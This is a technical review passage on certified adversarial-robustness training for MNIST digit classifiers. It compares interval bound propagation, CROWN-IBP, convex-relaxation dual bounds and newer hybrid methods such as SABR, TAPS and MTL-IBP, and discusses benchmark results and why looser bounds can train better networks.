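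Experiments with adversarial training on the original digits also suggest that little of the loss in clean accuracy is inherent in the data. Tsipras and colleagues' network had a clean accuracy of 99.31% after ordinary training, 99.36% after adversarial training at ε = 0.1, and 97.37% at ε = 0.3. When half of each training batch at ε = 0.3 consisted of unperturbed images, clean accuracy rose to 99.17%, while accuracy under attack fell only from 89.92% to 89.51%. If the data had made the two-point loss unavoidable, changing the training mixture could not have recovered most of it with so little loss of robustness.

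### Whether tight bounds require a less accurate network

The relaxation could itself reduce clean accuracy, since only networks with tight bounds can receive many certificates. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, compared several certified training methods with adversarial training. Clean error was higher with certified training than with adversarial training, by up to 2 points on MNIST, 25 on CIFAR-10 and 35 on Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, however, the best certified method had a lower error under attack than adversarial training.

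To study the causes of the loss in clean accuracy, De Bartolomeis and colleagues used artificial data in which each class lies on one of two concentric spheres. In one experiment, the radii of the spheres differed by 20 and perturbations had a length of at most 5, so a boundary halfway between the spheres would have been perfectly accurate and robust. Training against the dual bound still gave a clean error up to 25 points higher than adversarial training of the same kind of network. In further experiments, the gap grew as the perturbations became larger or the spheres moved closer together. They attribute this to unstable units.

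That gap could come from the relaxation or the training, but not from the data. The network may have no weights that are both accurate and easy to certify under the relaxation, or such weights may exist and training by gradient descent may have failed to reach them.

On binarised digits, adding a threshold layer in front of an ordinary network gives every correctly classified digit a certificate at ε = 0.3 without lowering clean accuracy, so the relaxation does not force a loss of accuracy here.

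This argument does not apply to the original digits, because grey pixels make the threshold units unstable. The relaxation may force some loss of clean accuracy there, but it does not force a clean error of 14.87%. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with a provable error of 7.02% at ε = 0.3, using interval bounds, and its clean error can't be higher than that. The triangle relaxation would certify at least as many images on the same network, because each triangle lies inside the rectangle that the interval bound allows.

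Wong and Kolter's formula might certify far fewer images because its lower slope is fixed. Zhang and colleagues tested it on another interval-trained network at ε = 0.3, where it failed to certify 97.77% of the images, compared with 10.68% for interval bounds. The formula may therefore be too loose to certify some accurate networks that the triangle relaxation could certify.

Interval training also restricts the weights. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) finds that interval training tightens its bounds through strong regularisation, and that wider networks do better. According to *CTBENCH* (2024), networks with less regularisation tend to have higher certified accuracy at small radii, but the relationship is unclear at large radii. Carelessly reducing the regularisation can lower certified accuracy.

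### Better networks that training may miss

With a threshold layer, the robust loss on binarised digits equals the ordinary loss. Gradient descent can make the ordinary loss very small, so a network with this layer would probably also have a lower robust loss, which is what robust training tries to minimise. Ding and colleagues' training did not find such a network.

The threshold may be hard to reach in small steps, because it needs a pair of filters for each pixel and one filter alone gives only partial protection. Filters that training has switched off may also be impossible to recover. If a unit is off throughout the ball around every training image, it doesn't affect the bound, so its weights receive no gradient.

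Related methods provide evidence that the starting weights matter. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* added its penalties only to the first stage of a two-stage method whose second stage uses interval bounds alone. This changed the second stage's starting weights, and certified accuracy improved. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) notes that this two-stage method still has to move gradually to interval bounds, even though its first stage uses tighter ones. It suggests that something other than loose bounds may limit training with linear relaxations.

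Adversarially trained networks can have the opposite problem, because they often fit the training images much better than the test images. Yang and colleagues reduced this gap with dropout, which switches off random units during training. On SVHN, dropout raised an adversarially trained network's clean accuracy from 91.68% to 93.05% and its accuracy under PGD from 54.17% to 57.90%. Dropout might not help a network that has much unused capacity.

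The threshold argument does not prove that training caused all of the lost accuracy on binarised digits. Someone who builds the layer by hand already knows that every pixel is black or white, whereas a network has to learn to use this during training. The certified network is also smaller than the ordinary networks in the comparison. A threshold would take up half the channels in its first layer, leaving one convolutional layer and 100 further units to recognise the digits. Such a network might still have an error rate below 2.35%, but Ding and colleagues did not train one.

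Two experiments would help to separate these causes. Training the certified design normally on binarised digits would show how much accuracy the design allows. Starting robust training from threshold weights would show whether the method preserves a good solution.

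## Interval bounds and later training methods

Wong and Kolter's training method left 37.70% of the original greyscale digits without a certificate at ε = 0.3, while later methods leave about 6%. Nearly all of these later methods train with a cruder bound than Wong and Kolter's, keeping only a lowest and a highest value for each unit.

### How interval propagation works

Interval bound propagation carries two numbers forward for every value in the network, a centre μ and a radius $r$. For the pixels, these are the original image and ε. A linear layer changes them to

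$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ is $W$ with every minus sign removed. The ReLU then acts on both ends of each range, $\mu' - r'$ and $\mu' + r'$. The midpoint and half-width of the result are the centre and radius for the next layer. The whole calculation takes about as long as running the network twice.

In the two-pixel example, these steps lead to the interval bound of −0.2:

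| Stage | Centre | Radius | Ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | (1, 0) | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.7 to 1.3 and −0.3 to 0.3 |
| Inputs to the hidden units | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.4 to 1.6 and −0.6 to 0.6 |
| After the ReLUs | (1, 0.3) | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.4 to 1.6 and 0 to 0.6 |
| Margin | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.2 to 1.6 |

The bound is loose because $|W|$ discards the signs of the weights. Raising $x_1$ raises both hidden units, and when both are active, their effects on the margin cancel, so the margin is $1 - 2x_2$. Interval bounds add the two effects instead. The excess grows quickly with more layers, as in Wong and Kolter's untrained networks, where one interval was more than 600 times as wide as the true range.

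But the looseness depends on the weights, which training can change. A network that computed $1 - 2x_2$ in a single unit would have the same margin at the original image, and the same true minimum over the ball, as the network with two units. Its interval lower bound would equal that minimum, 0.4.

### Training with intervals

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, showed that full-sized networks adapt in this way. Others had already trained with intervals, but the training was unstable, so Gowal and colleagues made several changes.

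They merged the last layer with the subtraction that gives the margin. Suppose a hidden unit $h$ ranges from 1 to 2, the true class scores $3h$ and the rival scores $2h$. Bounding the two scores separately guarantees only that the margin is at least 3 − 4 = −1. Merging them first gives $3h - 2h = h$, so the margin is at least 1.

They also mixed the robust loss with the ordinary one:

$$L = \kappa L_{\text{clean}} + (1 - \kappa) L_{\text{interval}}$$

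Training starts with κ = 1, which is ordinary training, and lowers κ to 0.5 or 0 while raising ε from zero. On MNIST this transition took 10,000 of the 60,000 training steps. The gradual increase in ε was essential. At ε = 0.4, no network trained without it got above 11.35% accuracy, the score for classifying every test digit as a 1.

The final training radius can also be larger than the test radius. The best interval-trained network at a test radius of 0.3 was trained at 0.4, and the best at 0.1 was trained at 0.2. With Wong and colleagues' method, the best network at each test radius was the one trained at that radius, so training at a larger radius did not help in the same way.

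The table gives the best result for each method on the original digits. Gowal and colleagues calculated the provable errors with an exact solver, allowing ten minutes per image:

| Training | Test radius | Clean error | PGD error | Provable robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues' method | 0.1 | 1.08% | 2.89% | 3.01% |
| Intervals | 0.1 | 1.06% | 2.11% | 2.23% |
| Wong and colleagues' method | 0.3 | 13.52% | 26.16% | 26.92% |
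| Intervals | 0.3 | 1.66% | 6.12% | 8.05% |
| Adversarial | 0.3 | 0.70% | 3.73% | no useful bound |

The two certified methods give similar results at the small radius. At a radius of 0.3, interval training cut the provable error by more than two thirds and the clean error by almost nine tenths.

Some of the improvement may come from using a larger network. Interval training needed so little memory and time that Gowal and colleagues could use a network with about five times as many units as the largest they could train with Wong and colleagues' method. On the small network, an epoch took 3.5 seconds with interval training and two minutes with Wong and colleagues' method, even with random projections.

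The exact solver also affects the provable error. Wong and colleagues had published a provable error of 43.10% for their small network at ε = 0.3, using the dual bound. The 26.92% in the table is for the same training method with a better certifier.

For interval-trained networks, the choice of certifier makes little difference to the provable error. At ε = 0.3, intervals alone gave a provable error of 8.21%, 16 images more than the exact solver's 8.05%. At ε = 0.1 the difference was 69 images. Gowal and colleagues also plotted a small network's reachable outputs and the interval box around them during training. The box was far too large at first, then shrank towards the true set.

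This tightness uses up some of the network's capacity. The first-layer filters of the interval-trained networks were mostly zeros, though less so than with Wong and colleagues' method. Gowal and colleagues concluded that interval training favours larger networks.

### Combining intervals with a linear bound

Intervals are loosest at the start of training, when the weights are still random. Zhang and colleagues designed CROWN-IBP to guide training better at that stage. It runs intervals forward to find a range for every hidden unit, then makes one backward pass from the margins to the pixels. The backward pass resembles Wong and Kolter's dual network but sets each unstable unit's lower slope separately to 0 or 1.

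CROWN-IBP therefore does not need Wong and Kolter's backward passes for the hidden units. On a small MNIST network, Wong and colleagues' method took eight times as long as CROWN-IBP and used four times as much memory, even with random projections.

The loss uses a weighted average of the two lower bounds on each margin, which is itself a valid lower bound. On MNIST, the weight shifts from the backward bound to the interval bound as ε grows, so by the end of training the average is just the interval bound.

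At ε = 0.3, the best CROWN-IBP network had a provable error of 7.02%, a clean error of 1.82% and a PGD error of 6.05%. Zhang and colleagues trained the same design with plain intervals and the same mixture of clean and robust loss, and got a provable error of 8.47% and a clean error of 2.12%. Since both runs end with the same objective, the difference must come from earlier in training. At ε = 0.1, CROWN-IBP reached a provable error of 2.24%.

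### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Intervals work well, but with a perfect optimiser a tighter bound would work better, at least when one relaxation is strictly tighter than the other. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* tested five bounds on the same MNIST networks at ε = 0.3, using each bound for both training and certification. It measured each bound's tightness on an ordinarily trained network by plotting the share of images the bound certified at each radius and calculating the area under the curve.

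| Bound | Tightness | Certified, convolutional network | Certified, dense network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% | 74.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 57.0% |
| CROWN-IBP's backward bound alone | 2.15 | 75.4% | 70.5% |
| Wong and Kolter's dual bound | 3.00 | 69.8% | 64.2% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | 57.3% |

Training with interval bounds, the loosest relaxation, produced the best network of each kind. hBox is a version of interval bounds that keeps exact formulas for stable units. Across six combinations of dataset and network, interval training did worse only once, by 0.7 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST.

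The convolutional column comes closest to a controlled comparison with the 2018 method. With the same network, data and radius, replacing the dual bound with intervals lowered the provable error from 30.2% to 13.2%.

The paper's explanation is that some tight bounds produce a loss surface that is hard for gradient descent to optimise. One problem is that the bound can jump when a weight changes slightly. For example, suppose a unit has input $t + w$, where $t$ is a pixel between −1 and 1 and $w$ is a learned weight, and the network's output is the unit's output plus 1. For any $w$ between −1 and 1, the lowest true output is 1. CROWN uses a lower slope of 0 when the unit's input range lies mostly below zero and a slope of 1 when it lies mostly above. Its lower bound on the output therefore drops from 1 to about 0 as $w$ rises past 0. The gradient on either side doesn't reflect this drop, and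 training may not recover after crossing it.

Wong and Kolter's dual bound is continuous, because its slope, $u/(u-l)$, approaches 1 as $l$ rises to zero and 0 as $u$ falls to zero, matching the formulas for stable units. Its problem is what the paper calls sensitivity. Suppose training moves the first-layer weights a distance δ along the gradient. An interval bound is piecewise linear in δ, because it uses only sums, fixed multiples and ReLUs. The dual bound contains the ratio $u/(u-l)$ at every unstable unit, and these ratios multiply from layer to layer, so the bound becomes a ratio of polynomials in δ. For a network with two hidden layers and 100 units in every layer, its degree is at most 60,000. A surface of such high degree can have many poor local optima, though the real surface may be much simpler than this upper limit suggests.

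To isolate the effect of jumps, the paper deliberately spoiled interval training. One version widened every range by a fixed amount ω before each ReLU. Another widened it by a varying amount, never more than ω, that jumped as the ends of the range moved. A setting $F$ controlled how frequent the jumps were. The table gives the average certified accuracy over four runs of the convolutional network:

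| Widening ω | No jumps | $F = 1$ | $F = 10$ | $F = 100$ | $F = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85.4% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 81.8% | 80.8% | 79.9% | 57.0% |
| 3 | 45.4% | 73.8% | 32.7% | 20.1% | 11.3% |

The versions with jumps are all about equally tight, and all are tighter than the version without jumps. A few jumps did not harm training, so the tighter bound gave better results than the version without jumps. Many large jumps ruined training. This is good evidence that both tightness and continuity matter.

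The evidence on sensitivity is weaker. Using intervals for the hidden ranges lowers CROWN's maximum degree from 60,000 to about 20,000 in the same hypothetical network, and training with the bound then produced better networks on MNIST. But the change also made the bound looser, so the comparison does not isolate sensitivity. Zhang and colleagues suspect that linear bounds shrink the weights too much, which could also be part of the explanation.

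The paper describes many attempts to repair the tight bounds, but removing one defect usually introduced another. Training with the repaired bounds never produced better networks than training with interval bounds.

### Training between an attack and a bound

More recent methods train on a value between PGD's underestimate of the worst loss in the ball and the interval method's overestimate. This value is not a guaranteed upper bound, so a small training loss does not prove robustness, even on the training images. After training, a verifier produces the certificates by splitting the problem into cases, and it is too slow to use during training.

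*CTBENCH*, a library and benchmark for certified training, covers the main methods. SABR uses PGD to find a high-loss image in the ball, then computes interval bounds over a much smaller box around it. In the two-pixel example, the worst image is (0.7, 0.3), in a corner of the ball. Interval bounds over a box of radius 0.1 that fits into that corner give a lowest margin of 0.2. The true lowest margin is 0.4, and interval bounds over the full ball give −0.2. Smaller boxes constrain the weights less, but may miss a misclassified image elsewhere in the ball.

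TAPS splits the network in two. It propagates intervals through the first part, then uses PGD to search the resulting box for worst-case inputs to the second part. The first step overestimates the worst-case loss and the second underestimates it, so their errors partly cancel. STAPS does the same but starts from a smaller input box.

MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses:

$$L = (1 - \alpha)\,L_{\text{PGD}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{interval}}$$

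CC-IBP averages the margins instead and then computes the loss. Both are expressive losses. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) defines an expressive loss as one that equals the attack loss at α = 0 and the interval loss at α = 1, and rises continuously between them. Adjusting α therefore lets the user choose how much clean accuracy to give up for certificates.

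### Accuracy on the original digits

Newer papers often compared their methods with old published figures for plain intervals. *CTBENCH* retrained everything with one network design, carefully chosen settings and the same verifier. On the original digits at ε = 0.3, it found:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 98.54% | 93.80% | 94.30% |
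| CROWN-IBP | 98.48% | 93.90% | 94.29% |
| SABR | 98.66% | 93.68% | 94.46% |
| TAPS | 98.56% | 93.95% | 94.66% |
| STAPS | 98.74% | 93.64% | 94.36% |
| MTL-IBP | 98.74% | 93.90% | 94.55% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 99.43% | about 0% | 93.83% |
| Adversarial (EDAC, a newer variant) | 99.51% | about 0% | 95.02% |

The adversarially trained networks may well be robust on most images. The "about 0%" means that the verifier, given 1,000 seconds per image, certified none of the first ten.

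For the other networks, certified accuracy is at most 0.8 points below accuracy under attack, so a perfect verifier could add no more than that. These networks withstand attacks about as well as adversarially trained ones, though their clean accuracy is still 0.7 to 1 point lower. Networks trained with the 2018 method were much less robust to attacks at this radius.

The newer losses have almost no advantage on this benchmark. In the original publications, TAPS led plain interval training by 0.52 points of certified accuracy. After retraining, the lead was 0.15 points, or 15 images. At ε = 0.1, TAPS led by 0.26 points, with 98.52% certified accuracy. The newer methods help much more on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the smaller of its two usual radii, where MTL-IBP certified 64.41% of images and plain interval training certified 55.99%.

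The six certified networks also tend to fail on the same images. At ε = 0.3, all six were certified on 9,180 of the test images and none on 452. If their failures were independent, the expected numbers would be 6,816 and practically zero. The remaining error therefore seems to come from particular images that are hard for this whole family of methods.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue that even a careful benchmark is misleading if it reports only one result per method. Raising certified accuracy usually lowers clean accuracy, and vice versa, so a method can look better or worse depending on which trade-off its developers chose. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos propose comparing each method's Pareto front, the set of settings where neither accuracy can be raised without lowering the other. They used an automatic search to try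 300 settings for each method on each benchmark.

On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the search found these networks, among others:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 98.52% | 94.00% |
| MTL-IBP | 98.66% | 93.73% |
| SABR | 98.77% | 93.43% |
| CROWN-IBP | 97.98% | 93.22% |

The certified accuracy of 94.00% is slightly higher than any in *CTBENCH* at this radius, and it comes from the oldest method in the table. Kaulen and colleagues think interval-based training has probably reached its limit on this benchmark, and they advise readers to be sceptical of small reported gains.

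They also criticise the common practice of choosing settings by test-set results, though they followed it here to keep their figures comparable with earlier ones. When they chose settings on separate validation images for CIFAR-10, the results were almost always worse. They did not repeat this check on MNIST, so the 94.00% may be a little too high.

De Palma's paper takes aim at the remaining gap in clean accuracy. It first trains a teacher network of the same design adversarially. The certified network, or student, then trains on an expressive loss with an extra term that penalises differences between the two networks' features, the values just before the last layer. Ideally the term would be the largest such difference over the ball:

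$$\max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \lVert h(x') - h^t(x) \rVert_2^2$$

where $h$ gives the student's features and $h^t$ the teacher's. Computing this exactly is too hard, so the method again combines an attack with intervals. The attack gives a lower estimate. For an upper one, intervals give a range for each of the student's features, and the method uses whichever end is farther from the teacher's value.

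De Palma reports significantly better trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy on image benchmarks, with student networks that are far easier to certify than their teachers. This works only if the teacher is robust. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the possible gain is small because adversarially trained networks are at most about one percentage point more accurate on clean digits.

### What the bounds allow a network to express

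Better training can't help if no suitable network exists, so several papers address which functions a network can compute while a given bound remains exact. The answer depends on the bound even for simple functions. The usual network for the absolute value of $t$ is ReLU($t$) + ReLU($-t$). For $t$ between −1 and 1, interval bounds give each unit a maximum of 1, so their upper bound on the sum is 2. The triangle relaxation bounds the two units above by the lines $(t + 1)/2$ and $(1 - t)/2$, which add up to 1, the true maximum.

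Rewriting the network cannot always remove such looseness. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* recounts an earlier proof that, for some convex piecewise-linear functions of one variable, no ReLU network has exact interval bounds. It also shows that the triangle relaxation has a similar limit with several variables, even for functions that are convex and always increasing. When networks with exact bounds exist, a tighter relaxation can allow exponentially more of them, which might make one easier to find.

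These limits, like the one Mao and colleagues proved for relaxing several units together, concern exact bounds for every input region. They don't determine the highest accuracy possible, because Baader and colleagues proved in 2020 that networks with interval certificates can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Such a network might be enormous, and the proof doesn't show that training would find it.

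For black-and-white pixels, interval bounds are enough to prove that a small network removes every perturbation at ε = 0.3. When the threshold layer applies one ReLU after another, all later radii are zero. The version with two units side by side computes the same function, but interval bounds can't prove that it removes the perturbations because they treat the two outputs as independent. For a white pixel, the outputs range from 0.4 to 1 and from 0 to 0.6. Their true difference is always 0.4, but interval bounds give a range of −0.2 to 1.

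Interval training would therefore have to find the sequential version, which takes two layers. Whether it would do so on binarised digits is an open question, since Gowal and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, *CTBENCH* and Kaulen and colleagues all used the original grey digits. At 3.5 seconds per epoch, training the small network for 100 epochs to test this would take about six minutes.
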